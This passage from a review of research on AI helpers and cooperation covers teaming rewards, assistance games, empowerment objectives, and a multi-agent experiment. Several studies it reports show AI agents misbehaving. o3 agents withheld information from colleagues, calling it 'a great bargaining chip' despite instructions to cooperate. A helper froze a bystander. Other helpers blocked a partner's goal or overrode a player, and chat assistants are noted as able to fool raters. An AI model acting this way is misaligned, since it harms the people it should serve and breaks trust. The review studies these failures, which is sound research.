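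The second correlation is more informative. In the optional kitchen, COLE's teams delivered 3.8 soups with 1.9 constructive interdependencies, or one for every two soups. The score there is a very weak measure of whether the two players worked together, and most published comparisons of these agents report only the score.

### Paying for cooperation directly

If the shared reward doesn't lead agents to cooperate, designers can add a reward that does. Biswas and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment, with the formula

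training reward = task reward + 0.3 × teaming reward

where the teaming reward counts constructive interdependencies. They trained FCP, MEP and HSP agents for 5 million steps with and without the addition. With it, constructive interdependence rose throughout training. Without it, it barely changed. The task scores were about the same either way.

In the relay example, a bonus of 4 points for a successful relay lowers the threshold from 3/7 to 1/3, because 6/14 becomes 6/18. More pairs of learners would then start above the threshold and learn to cooperate.

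So far the result covers only training, so it doesn't show that the agents would accept more onions from a person, which they had done badly. It is also a little surprising that the scores didn't rise, since passing onions over the counter is supposed to be faster. The agents may have added handovers that saved no time, or may not have trained long enough to benefit from them.

### When working separately is the better plan

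Low interdependence is not a fault in itself. If each player stands next to the onions and a pot, passing onions wastes time, and a good team would have no interdependencies. Working mostly apart may also be reasonable in Counter Circuit, since the HSP agent scored 160 points with the simulated human. An agent can also be right not to accept a trigger if it is already carrying an onion or the pot is full.

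A bonus for cooperation can therefore lead robots to learn a worse method. Suppose the house has a narrow landing, so the relay is worth only 9 points while working alone is still worth 10. A 2-point bonus makes the relay worth 11 in training, and the robots learn it even though it is slower.

The definition of constructive interdependence prevents the crudest versions of this, such as earning the bonus by passing the same onion back and forth or covering the counter with onions that nobody uses. But the definition doesn't compare a handover with what the players could have done separately. If one player walks across the kitchen to give an onion to a partner standing beside a crate of them, the handover counts in full as long as the onion ends up in a soup.

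A stricter measure would count a handover only if it got the soup made sooner than the best plan without it. That is easy to calculate in a small kitchen but difficult in a house. Another option is to reward the helper for expanding what its partner can do, which doesn't require defining a good handover. For the human games, Biswas and colleagues could at least estimate how much time the team lost to each unaccepted onion, which would separate harmful neglect from sensible independence.

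### Several measures instead of one

Other tasks show the same gap between scores and cooperation. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) introduces a test in which agents choose among jobs on a map, travel to them and carry them out. If several agents choose the same job, the nearest one keeps it and the others lose a turn. Among the pairs of learning methods compared, 121 had average scores within 1% of each other. In 31 of these, one method had at least twice as many clashes over jobs as the other, and in 38, one method's agents lost at least twice as many turns as the other's.

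They then penalised agents for losing a clash, much as Biswas and colleagues rewarded handovers. Clashes fell by 22%, 12% and 4% for three learning methods, while the task scores changed by less than 0.4%. An agent that loses a clash loses only one turn, which is probably little compared with the time agents spend travelling. In both experiments, the added reward changed how the agents worked together but left the score roughly unchanged.

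Cardei and colleagues argue against replacing the score with a single measure of coordination. In their warehouse simulations, the robots on one team almost never blocked one another, but the team made only 0.12 deliveries per episode. A team trained with another method had 14 times the rate of blocked moves and made 2.7 deliveries per episode. Judged by blocked moves, the first team looks better coordinated only because it hardly did anything. Cardei and colleagues recommend reading several measures together with the score: how often agents interfere with each other, whether they complete joint work, how they divide it and how much effort they waste.

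They also want to keep what agents train on separate from what researchers measure. Once an agent has trained on the teaming reward to produce constructive interdependencies, a high count of them is weaker evidence that it is a good partner, so researchers need another test, such as how long its partner spends waiting.

### Adapting to a new partner

An agent that recognises what kind of partner it has could cooperate with partners who want to and otherwise work alone. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, trained an Overcooked agent along these lines. One part of the agent tracks the game over time and picks one of five or six skills, and another chooses the moves for that skill. The agent trained with 16 partners of varied style and ability, and earned a bonus for making its skills differ from each other, because otherwise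 they tend to collapse into a single way of playing.

Ahmad and colleagues recruited 30 people online, 24 of whom completed both sessions, one with this agent and one with an earlier agent called HiPT. Teams with the new agent scored higher in all five kitchens. The researchers report an improvement of 22% to 47% in the text, but the scores in their table work out to 30% to 75%. In Counter Circuit the average score was 63 with the new agent and 40 with HiPT, and in Forced Coordination it was 35 with the new agent and 20 with HiPT.

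The scores are good, but they are all that Ahmad and colleagues compared. In Forced Coordination, a higher score almost certainly means more cooperation, since every soup needs four items to cross the counter. In Counter Circuit, the agent may have accepted more of what people offered, or it may just have made soup faster by itself. Ahmad and colleagues recorded every player's movements, so they could tell which by counting the handovers.

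## Rewarding the helper for what the partner becomes able to do

Designers can give the helper no task score of its own, rather than adding a bonus for handovers to that score. In one of the two main approaches, called an assistance game, the helper has the same reward as the partner and must infer what earns it. In the other, the helper is rewarded for widening what the partner can reach or do, whatever the partner turns out to want. Both approaches have helped real people in small studies. But a helper rewarded for expanding the partner's options may ignore useful work, and in some experiments it blocked the partner's goal.

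### Assistance games

An assistance game has two players who share a reward, but only the partner knows the goal behind it. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace the idea to Fern and colleagues' 2014 model, in which the helper had to work out the player's recipe or target, and to a 2016 paper that called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. At each step, both players act and both receive R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the situation, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the helper, and θ describes the goal. The helper's policy can depend on everything that has happened so far, but not on θ. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward:

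J = E[Σ γ^(t−1) × R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ)]

Here γ makes later rewards count for less, and the average covers all the goals the partner might have.

In the house with the couch, only the boxes the man wanted in the kitchen would count, and the robot would have to find out which those were. Watching him could therefore increase its reward, as could moving the couch. The robot would gain nothing by merely seeming helpful. By contrast, many chat assistants are trained on people's ratings of their answers, and an assistant can sometimes get a good rating by fooling the rater.

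### Building a house without seeing the plan

Earlier researchers had mostly solved assistance games with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10^400 possible goals, based on the video game Minecraft. Only the partner sees the plan of the house. Both players gain a point whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point for each mistake.

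A helper trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method learned to build almost nothing, because its blocks were usually wrong early in training. The shared reward also rose and fell with the partner's actions, which made it hard for the helper to learn what its own actions had achieved. Rewarding the helper only for its own blocks, and adding an incentive to place correct ones, raised its contribution to 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such a reward could be dangerous, because the helper might stop the partner from acting so that it could do the work itself.

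Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the partner will do next. The helper then simulates sequences of actions by both players, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess, and looks for the action with the best expected result across the houses the partner might want. The helper trained with a simulated partner that combined planning with imitation of five people's recorded play.

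The table compares it with two helpers that learned by imitation, all working with the simulated partner:

| Helper | House completed | Partner's building actions | Built by the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitates people building | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study, 16 participants each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the better-trained imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. They rated the imitator 1.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the participant broke one of the extra blocks,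 it removed the others.

The helper did all this by placing and removing blocks, which is direct progress. In another version of the game, players have to collect materials and can hand them to each other, which would be an enabling action. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the version with unlimited materials because helping is harder when the helper can't simply fetch supplies. The study therefore shows that a helper can infer a complicated goal and work towards it, but not whether it would clear a path, although the reward gives it a reason to.

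### Counting the places a partner can reach

The second approach doesn't require the helper to know the partner's goal. It usually relies on empowerment, a measure from 2005 of how much an agent's actions can influence where it ends up. For an agent in situation s, it is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s) = max [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)]

A is a sequence of actions of fixed length, S′ is the state that follows, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. The first term is large if many different outcomes are possible, and the second subtracts the part that is due to chance.

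If each action has only one possible result, the second term is zero, and the first is largest when the agent is equally likely to end up in each state it can reach. With n reachable states, empowerment is log₂ n.

Suppose the man in the wheelchair can reach two rooms with the couch in his way and seven once it is moved. If each room counts as one state, moving the couch raises his empowerment from log₂ 2 = 1 bit to log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits, a gain of about 1.8 bits. A robot with this reward would earn something as soon as it moved the couch. It would earn nothing for carrying a box to the kitchen, or for any other delivery, because he could still reach only the same rooms.

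Because of the logarithm, extra options matter most to someone who has few. Opening an eighth room would add only 0.2 bits. The length of the action sequence also matters, because moving the couch adds nothing if the sequence is too short for the man to get past where the couch was.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), by a different group from CHAIC's, illustrates the measure with a robot that operates four doors. One door is too small for the person and two lead to the same place, so opening all four would empower the person no more than opening two well-chosen ones.

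### Helping someone whose goal is unknown

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues compared this approach with goal inference on a small grid. A simulated person was trapped by blocks too heavy to move, either in a corner or in the centre, and the helper could move the blocks. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials, with the average number of steps in the successful ones:

| Helper | Person in a corner | Person in the centre |
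|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100%, 4.4 steps | 100%, 2.6 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.5 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers the goal from every space on the grid | 90%, 4.4 steps | 50%, 2.3 steps |
| Maximises empowerment | 100%, 5.2 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

When the list of goals was short and correct, goal inference was as reliable as empowerment and faster. When the list was long or wrong, the goal-inference helper sometimes put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the helper no new information, so neither made further progress. The empowerment helper avoided this but took longer, presumably because it also made room in directions the person didn't need. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues suggest combining the methods, since a helper that switched to empowerment during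 a standstill would move the block away.

In another study, 20 people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. A helper shared the controls but couldn't see the landing site. Both versions of the helper earned a reward for successful landings, and one also earned a small bonus for empowerment. Calculating empowerment exactly was too slow, so the bonus came from simulating ten random continuations and measuring how widely the final positions varied. People landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it. The helper with the bonus had learned to steady the craft, which made it easier to steer.

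When the bonus was too large, the helper overrode the player and kept the craft hovering. Landing is the goal of the game, but it leaves the player with fewer options than staying in the air, where the craft can still go in many directions.

### A helper that blocks the way

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) rewarded a helper for how much choice its partner had. Their simplest measure of choice is the number of states the partner can reach within a fixed number of steps, given how it behaves. Unlike empowerment, choice includes variation in outcomes that is due to chance. If actions have no random effects, an entropy-based version of choice equals empowerment, provided empowerment is calculated based on how the partner actually chooses its actions.

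In one test, the partner could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. In another, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a short corridor. A helper that looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future held the door in the first test and kept out of the way in the second. Some short-sighted helpers blocked the entrance to the corridor in the second test, because a partner in a dead end has few places to go.

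Getting the look-ahead right can be difficult. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tried Du, Tiomkin and colleagues' method with look-aheads from 1 to 12 steps. The helper opened the door with look-aheads of 2 to 5 steps and left the corridor free with only 1 or 2, so 2 steps was the only setting that worked in both tests.

For larger problems, Franzmeyer and colleagues used a simpler measure, based on how evenly the partner's policy spreads its probability over possible next actions. They tested it in a game where two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The partner collected about as many apples with a helper trained on this measure as with one trained on the partner's own reward.

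That is a strong result, but the measure scores a partner low when it knows exactly where it wants to go and high when it is merely undecided. The helper's reward also came from the partner's actual policy, so the helper didn't have to estimate that policy by watching.

The approach can also work outside mazes. In another experiment, a helper shared out three kinds of supplies between two partners, each of whom wanted only two kinds. When the helper distributed them at random, the partners failed to get what they wanted 34% of the time. The failure rate fell to 7% or 8% when the helper maximised their choice, about the same as when it trained on their actual preferences.

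### Measuring the influence a partner really has

An option counts towards empowerment even if the partner never uses it. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead use effective empowerment, which measures how much the partner's actions influence later states while the partner behaves as usual. To estimate it, they train two predictors of the future, only one of which receives the partner's latest action as input. The more this input improves the prediction, the more the action mattered, and the more reward the helper receives.

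They also connect this measure to what the partner wants. Under certain assumptions,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × (partner's average reward)

where β describes how strongly the partner favours better actions and e is the constant 2.718. A helper that raises effective empowerment therefore raises the minimum that the partner's average reward can be. The proof assumes that the partner's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, that every state is reachable, and that the measure looks far enough into the future. The average is also over all possible goals, so the result promises nothing about the goal a particular partner has.

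On a grid with two obstacles, the new method did about as well as Du, Tiomkin and colleagues' method. With more obstacles it did much better, and the older method did worse than acting at random. Myers and colleagues also tested it in three Overcooked kitchens with a simulated human:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Du, Tiomkin and colleagues' method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
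| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method scored between 21% and 40% more than a helper that acted at random. It also outscored a helper that inferred the partner's reward, but that comparison is less informative because the version tested was at best slightly better than random.

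### Writing only the obvious code

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code while a person types. Such models often continue past the point where the person has to make a decision, and the person then has to find and fix any wrong guesses. Ellis and colleagues trained theirs to write the predictable part and stop.

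One training method cut existing programs off at random points and used a language model to estimate the probability of the text that followed. The helper then trained on the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.97 and 0.30, and the threshold is 0.8. The first three together have a probability of 0.83, and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.25. The helper would learn to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

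Predictable text gives little information about where a program is going, so the person typing it has little influence at that moment. The method estimates only an upper limit on this influence. It needs no ratings from people because it trains on finished programs.

In a study with 18 programmers, Ellis and colleagues compared this helper with the same model before the extra training, limited to short suggestions. Each person used each helper for 15 minutes, and neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which.

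| | Trained to stop at decisions | Untrained, short suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred for use in practice | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

People accepted a larger share of the trained helper's suggestions, but it made far fewer. The averages imply that each person accepted about 17 of its suggestions, compared with 21 of the untrained helper's. The trained helper's advantage was therefore mainly that it interrupted less and left less to correct. These figures don't show whether people wrote better programs with it. In simulations, another language model playing the programmer solved more problems with the trained helper than with any of the alternatives, which is some evidence that people might too.

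A preference after 15 minutes is also weak evidence of lasting effects. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real-world AI assistant use, warns that optimising assistants for short-term satisfaction may undermine people's long-term empowerment.

This helper does part of the task itself, unlike one that clears a path. It does only the part that the partner would have done in the same way. A household robot trained like this might carry the man's box along the hallway and stop where he has to choose a room.

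### Options nobody needs

A robot that maximises the number of rooms the man can reach will move the couch even if he doesn't want to leave the living room. It may then clear out the attic and the garage while the boxes he wants stay where they are. In the worked example with 3,000 frames, the rule for clearing a path depended on the probability that he was stuck, but the reward for empowerment is the same whether he is 90% or 1% likely to want to pass.

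One reply is to combine empowerment with a score for the task, as Du, Tiomkin and colleagues did in Lunar Lander. Suppose the robot earns one point per box and c points for each bit of empowerment it adds. Moving the couch means three fewer boxes but adds 1.8 bits, so it is worthwhile if c is above 1.7. Clearing an unused storeroom, the eighth room, means one fewer box and adds 0.2 bits, so it is worthwhile only if c is above 5.2. If c is between 1.7 and 5.2, the robot makes the right choice in both cases. But whatever the value of c, the robot will treat a man who wants to leave the living room the same as one who doesn't.

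Effective empowerment comes closer to doing so, because a room he never tries to enter adds nothing to it. But if he has given up on the hallway, clearing it won't change what his usual actions achieve, so the robot gets little reward for moving the couch until he tries the hallway again.

Helping someone do what they want can also reduce their options. Myers and colleagues point out that a family with a child has fewer choices of holiday, but that an assistant shouldn't try to stop people from having children. Their Overcooked helper showed a milder conflict between influence and progress. It waited for the partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. This gave the partner's action more influence, but filling the second pot first might have produced soup sooner.

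Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, keep the helper ignorant of people's actual goals on purpose, because goals change and are hard to identify. They measure a person's power by the goals the person could attain:

power = log₂ Σ C²

C is the probability of attaining a goal, reduced for delay, and the sum is over all the person's possible goals. Two goals that the man can certainly attain give him 1 bit, as before. Four goals with a 50% chance each give him log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits, so the formula gives more weight to options he can rely on. The probabilities also depend on how he is likely to behave, so an open door he doesn't know about would count for little.

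This version partly addresses the neglect of deliveries. A robot that reliably does what the man asks makes more goals attainable for him, so it has a reason to obey when he asks for a box. If he doesn't ask, it has little reason to bring one, because his possible goals include both having the boxes in the kitchen and having them stay where they are. Heitzig and Potham propose, as a working hypothesis, that a helper can be useful without knowing anyone's actual goals. Their paper is purely theoretical and leaves experiments to a companion paper.

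### When one person's options cost another's

If the robot pushes the couch out of the man's way and into someone else's doorway, his empowerment rises and theirs falls. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured how often this happens. They generated 400 small grids, each with a user, a helper that served only the user, and a bystander. They then compared the bystander's effective empowerment with what it would have been if the helper had acted at random. The table shows how often the bystander lost some:

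| What the helper can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues' definition counts any loss, however small. A helper whose actions had no systematic effect on the bystander might therefore score around 50%, so the figures near 50% are weak evidence of harm. The 96% figure is much stronger evidence. That helper froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user, probably because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment helper had less reason to do this, since its calculations already allowed for a bystander who moved at random.

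Some of the harm came from the helper leaving things alone. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the helper learned to leave it there because the user's goals never appeared in that corner. A robot that served only the man's housemate could leave the couch in the hallway for the same reason.

An obvious remedy is to reward the helper for both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried adding the two together in 106 layouts where serving only the user had reduced the bystander's empowerment. It rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals.

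Adding up people's power can also favour the person who already has more. Suppose the robot could put the couch in front of the man's last open doorway, which would cut him from two rooms to one but let his housemate reach eight rooms instead of three. He would lose 1 bit and the housemate would gain 1.4, so a robot that maximised the sum would move the couch there. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives more weight to the people with the least power. In its simplest setting, the robot divides 1 by the number of rooms each person can reach and tries to minimise the sum of the results. That sum is 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.83 before the move and 1 + 1/8 = 1.13 after it, so the robot leaves the couch where it is. The designer still has to decide how much extra weight to give the person with less, and the robot has to know about everyone who uses the house.

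## Language models that withhold free help

Moving a couch takes time away from carrying boxes, so a robot that leaves the couch alone may be making a sensible choice. Yadav and colleagues removed that trade-off in an experiment where language-model agents could help each other without setting back their own work and were told to cooperate. Most of the models still fell far short of what full cooperation would have achieved, and the researchers attribute much of the shortfall to agents withholding information. That explanation fits OpenAI's o3 fairly well, but the smaller o3-mini more likely fell short because it was overloaded than because it withheld help.

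### The experiment

Ten agents, all running on the same model, work for a fictional company for 20 rounds. They start with 100 pieces of information divided among them, such as a department's budget or a region's market data. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four randomly chosen pieces. Once an agent has all four, it can submit the task for $10,000 and receive a new one.

Other agents hold most of what an agent needs, and a public directory lists who has what. On its turn, an agent can make requests, answer others' requests and submit finished tasks, all without limit. An agent keeps a copy of any piece it sends. It could also send a false value, which would reduce the recipient's revenue but not the sender's. Every agent's prompt includes an instruction to cooperate with the others to maximise the system's overall revenue.

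Sending a piece is therefore an enabling action with no opportunity cost. If agent i submits nᵢ tasks, its own revenue and the group's revenue are

Rᵢ = $10,000 × nᵢ and W = R₁ + R₂ + … + R₁₀

Sending a colleague the last piece of a task adds $10,000 to W, which the sender is instructed to maximise, but nothing to the sender's own Rᵢ. This mismatch is called the instruction-utility gap.

The payoff is neutral only for a single exchange, though. Over 20 rounds, an agent could gain by holding a piece back if its colleagues would send theirs only in return. If everyone sends freely, bargaining only wastes time.

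The best policy is simply for an agent to ask for everything it lacks, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A task then takes two rounds, one to ask and one to submit, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A program that followed this policy averaged 204 because agents collect copies over time and sometimes already have what a new task needs.

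### How the models did

Yadav and colleagues ran each of eight models five times:

| Model | Tasks finished | Share of the 204 | Requests answered | Ready tasks submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 79% | 108% | 99.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 65% | 88% | 90% |
| o3-mini | 103 | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 46% | 52% | 90% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 39% | 45% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 30% | 66% | 68% |
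| o3 | 34 | 17% | 60% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 6% | 77% | 11% |

The share of requests answered can exceed 100% because it includes pieces that agents sent without being asked.

The gap between o3 and o3-mini is striking because o3 is the more capable model. Across all eight models, the correlation between output and a popular rating of chat models was only 0.16. Yadav and colleagues conclude from this that capability doesn't predict cooperation, but eight models are too few to show that, since the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

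The last column also shows that o3's agents submitted only 45% of the tasks for which they had every piece. Since they finished 34 tasks, about 77 must have become ready, and submitting the rest would have more than doubled their output. Selfishness can't explain this, because an agent loses $10,000 when it leaves its own finished task unsubmitted.

### Automating one side of the exchange

To separate unwillingness from incompetence, Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the system asked for every missing piece each round, and the agents only had to answer requests and submit tasks. Low output here would suggest that agents weren't sending what others needed. In the other condition, the system answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask and submit. Low output there would point to incompetence. The table shows the share of the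 ceiling that each model reached:

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the clearest case of a model failing through incompetence rather than unwillingness. It did well when the system requested information on its behalf, but badly when it had to ask for itself. By contrast, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini did very well when the system answered requests on their behalf, but poorly when they had to answer themselves. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three could do the work but withheld or delayed information, and that technical limitations can't explain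 the result.

However, automating the answers also spares each agent the work of reading its colleagues' requests, finding the pieces and copying out their names and values in the required format. The 92% to 95% in the last column therefore shows that the three models could ask and submit when they had nothing else to do, but not that they could do so while also answering everyone.

### Whether o3-mini was unwilling or overloaded

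o3-mini answered 95% of requests when nothing was automated, which is hard to explain if it was reluctant to share. Its output fell by two thirds when the system made the requests instead, although this should have made its work easier.

Automated requests also changed how much the agents had to answer. At the start, each agent lacks about seven of the eight pieces it needs, so each receives about seven requests per round on average. The system repeats any unmet request and sends it to every agent listed as holding the piece, so a model that falls behind receives old requests along with new ones.

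The appendix gives some support to this explanation. When requests were automated, o3-mini's agents answered 76.5% of them, down from 94.6%, and submitted 60.7% of their ready tasks, down from 95.4%. Reluctance to help others could explain the drop in answers but not the drop in submissions. Messages per finished task rose from 4.4 to 23.3. Multiplying by the number of finished tasks gives about 820 messages per run, up from 450, so the agents had far more to read and got less done.

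The number of tasks that became ready also fell, from 108 to about 58. Slow or missing answers must have caused much of that drop, but an overloaded agent also answers slowly.

The response rates are uncertain. Another table in the appendix, which appears to cover the same baseline runs, gives o3-mini's rate as 70.5% instead of 94.6%. If the 70.5% is comparable with the 76.5%, o3-mini's agents didn't become less responsive.

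The reported results of an experiment with 20 agents can't be compared with the earlier ones to show further overload. The reported share of ready tasks submitted falls for every model, from 95% to 47% for o3-mini, but the figures for 20 agents exactly match the number of finished tasks divided by 400, the approximate ceiling for a group of that size. When both of o3-mini's results are measured against the ceiling for the group's size, the fall is only from about 50% to 47%.

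Overload alone can't explain the results for every model, since Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the same automated requests well. But models may differ in how well they handle a long list of requests. Yadav and colleagues could test for overload by varying the number of automated requests. If o3-mini answered nearly all of them at two per round and far fewer at ten, overload would be the better explanation.

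### What the agents wrote

Each agent had to explain its strategy in a field called "private thoughts" before the next agent's turn. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage, or putting the agent's own tasks first. They left out ambiguous phrases such as "wait for response", which could mean that an agent was waiting for a colleague.

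Such language appeared in 39.3% of o3's notes, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and 2.7% of DeepSeek-R1's. The other five models had 0.3% or less. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro's notes more often described answering colleagues first.

For o3-mini, the figure was 0.1%. Its agents wrote almost nothing about withholding in their notes, even though these runs averaged 27 finished tasks, far below its baseline of 103. This is further evidence that o3-mini wasn't holding back on purpose.

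The notes are good evidence that o3 treated sharing as a negotiation, but weaker evidence of why. One agent wrote that it would wait before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", although it would have kept a copy anyway. The printed instructions don't appear to mention this, and they describe sending as a way to "transfer" information, so the agent may have thought it would lose the piece. It could have learned otherwise from its list of holdings, where pieces remained after it sent them, but Yadav and colleagues still go too far in ruling out misunderstanding.

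They also describe the bargaining as spontaneous, because the environment had no market mechanics or financial framing. It had no market, but in the prompt the agents work for a company, have instructions to maximise revenue and can see each agent's earnings on a board. A sample prompt from the middle of a run also includes earlier messages in which agents offer to trade. Once one agent starts bargaining, the others read the offers and may copy them, especially when all ten run on the same model.

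Searching for phrases also has limits. An agent that writes "secure what I need first" counts as uncooperative even if it then answers every request in the same turn. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations models write may justify their choices without having caused them. Rarely writing about withholding doesn't guarantee good results, since GPT-4.1-mini rarely did so and finished the fewest tasks.

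### Three remedies

Yadav and colleagues tried three small changes. The first added an explicit protocol to the prompt: request what you need, send what others request, and submit as soon as you can. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece, a tenth of the value of a task. The third hid the other agents' earnings. The table shows finished tasks:

| Model | Baseline | Explicit protocol | Bonus for sharing | Hidden standings |
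|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output and helped it more than the protocol did. This is probably the best evidence that o3 was unwilling to share, because paying for answers doesn't reduce the number of requests an agent must handle. For o3-mini, the bonus helped least of the three, though the differences are small.

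Still, the agents didn't train on these payments. The bonus was presumably just part of the prompt, so it may have worked partly by drawing attention to sending. Developers could also reward sharing during training. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), agents that each saw part of a table of ratings earned rewards for providing and requesting useful information. They shared more as a result, and their general performance changed little.

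The protocol takes little effort to implement and helped every model at least a little. Yadav and colleagues see it as a remedy for incompetence, but it also tells agents to send what others ask for, so it addresses unwillingness too. It doubled the output of GPT-5-mini, one of the three models they had earlier classed as able but uncooperative.

DeepSeek-R1's gain of 78%, from 46% of the ceiling to 82% with the protocol, may be inflated by an unusually poor baseline. Without any remedy, it reached 76% in runs of 10 rounds and 68% in runs of 30, but only 46% in the standard runs of 20.

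Hiding the standings had the most mixed effects. GPT-4.1-mini's output doubled, but only from 12 tasks to 25. Claude Sonnet 4 finished 15% fewer tasks, perhaps because it had used the public information to coordinate, although its results varied widely between runs. The change also removed public system messages and each agent's record of its own earlier notes. An agent that can't reread its plan to hold out for a better trade may drop it, so the benefit may have had little to do with the standings.

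*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) offers one explanation for the mixed results. It tested groups of ten identical agents in six games and varied how much they could see of each other's past actions. Seeing more tended to help or make no difference when the agents' individual behaviour suited the group's goal, but it often made things worse when agents could benefit from others' effort without contributing. Hiding information may help a group that has started to compete and harm one that is already cooperating.

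### Newer models

All eight models date from 2025, and no one seems to have repeated the experiment with their successors. The closest newer tests measure somewhat different things.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested whether agents would find out which of a partner's options was unsafe. Finding out meant paying a small fee and giving up a reward of their own. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the information every time, Claude Opus 4.8 90% of the time, Muse Spark 1.1 51% and Claude Fable 5 27%. Even without the fee, agents that helped would lose their own reward, so the test can't show what these models do when help is free. The results also depended heavily on the setup. In a version with scripted partners, Fable 5 helped in 98% of the decisions where helping lowered its own payoff.

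Newer work seems to weaken the claim that capability doesn't predict cooperation. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) compared how well eleven models solved problems alone and in teams. The weakest lost about half of their solo success when they had to coordinate, and stronger models lost less. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested 19 models on 240 tasks and also found that general capability predicted much of a model's score as a teammate. They counted only tasks that a model could solve alone with all the facts, so a low score is less likely to reflect mere incompetence. Models of nearly equal capability still differed by up to 11 points.

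Some of these tasks are close to the problem of free help. In one group, a teammate has a decisive fact without realising that it matters, and the model has to get it by asking. Gemini 4 Argon passed 94% of these tests, Claude Opus 5.5 92% and GPT-6 Astra 91%, while open-weight models averaged 30%. However, these tests measure whether a model asks for information, not whether it withholds information from others, as o3 apparently did.

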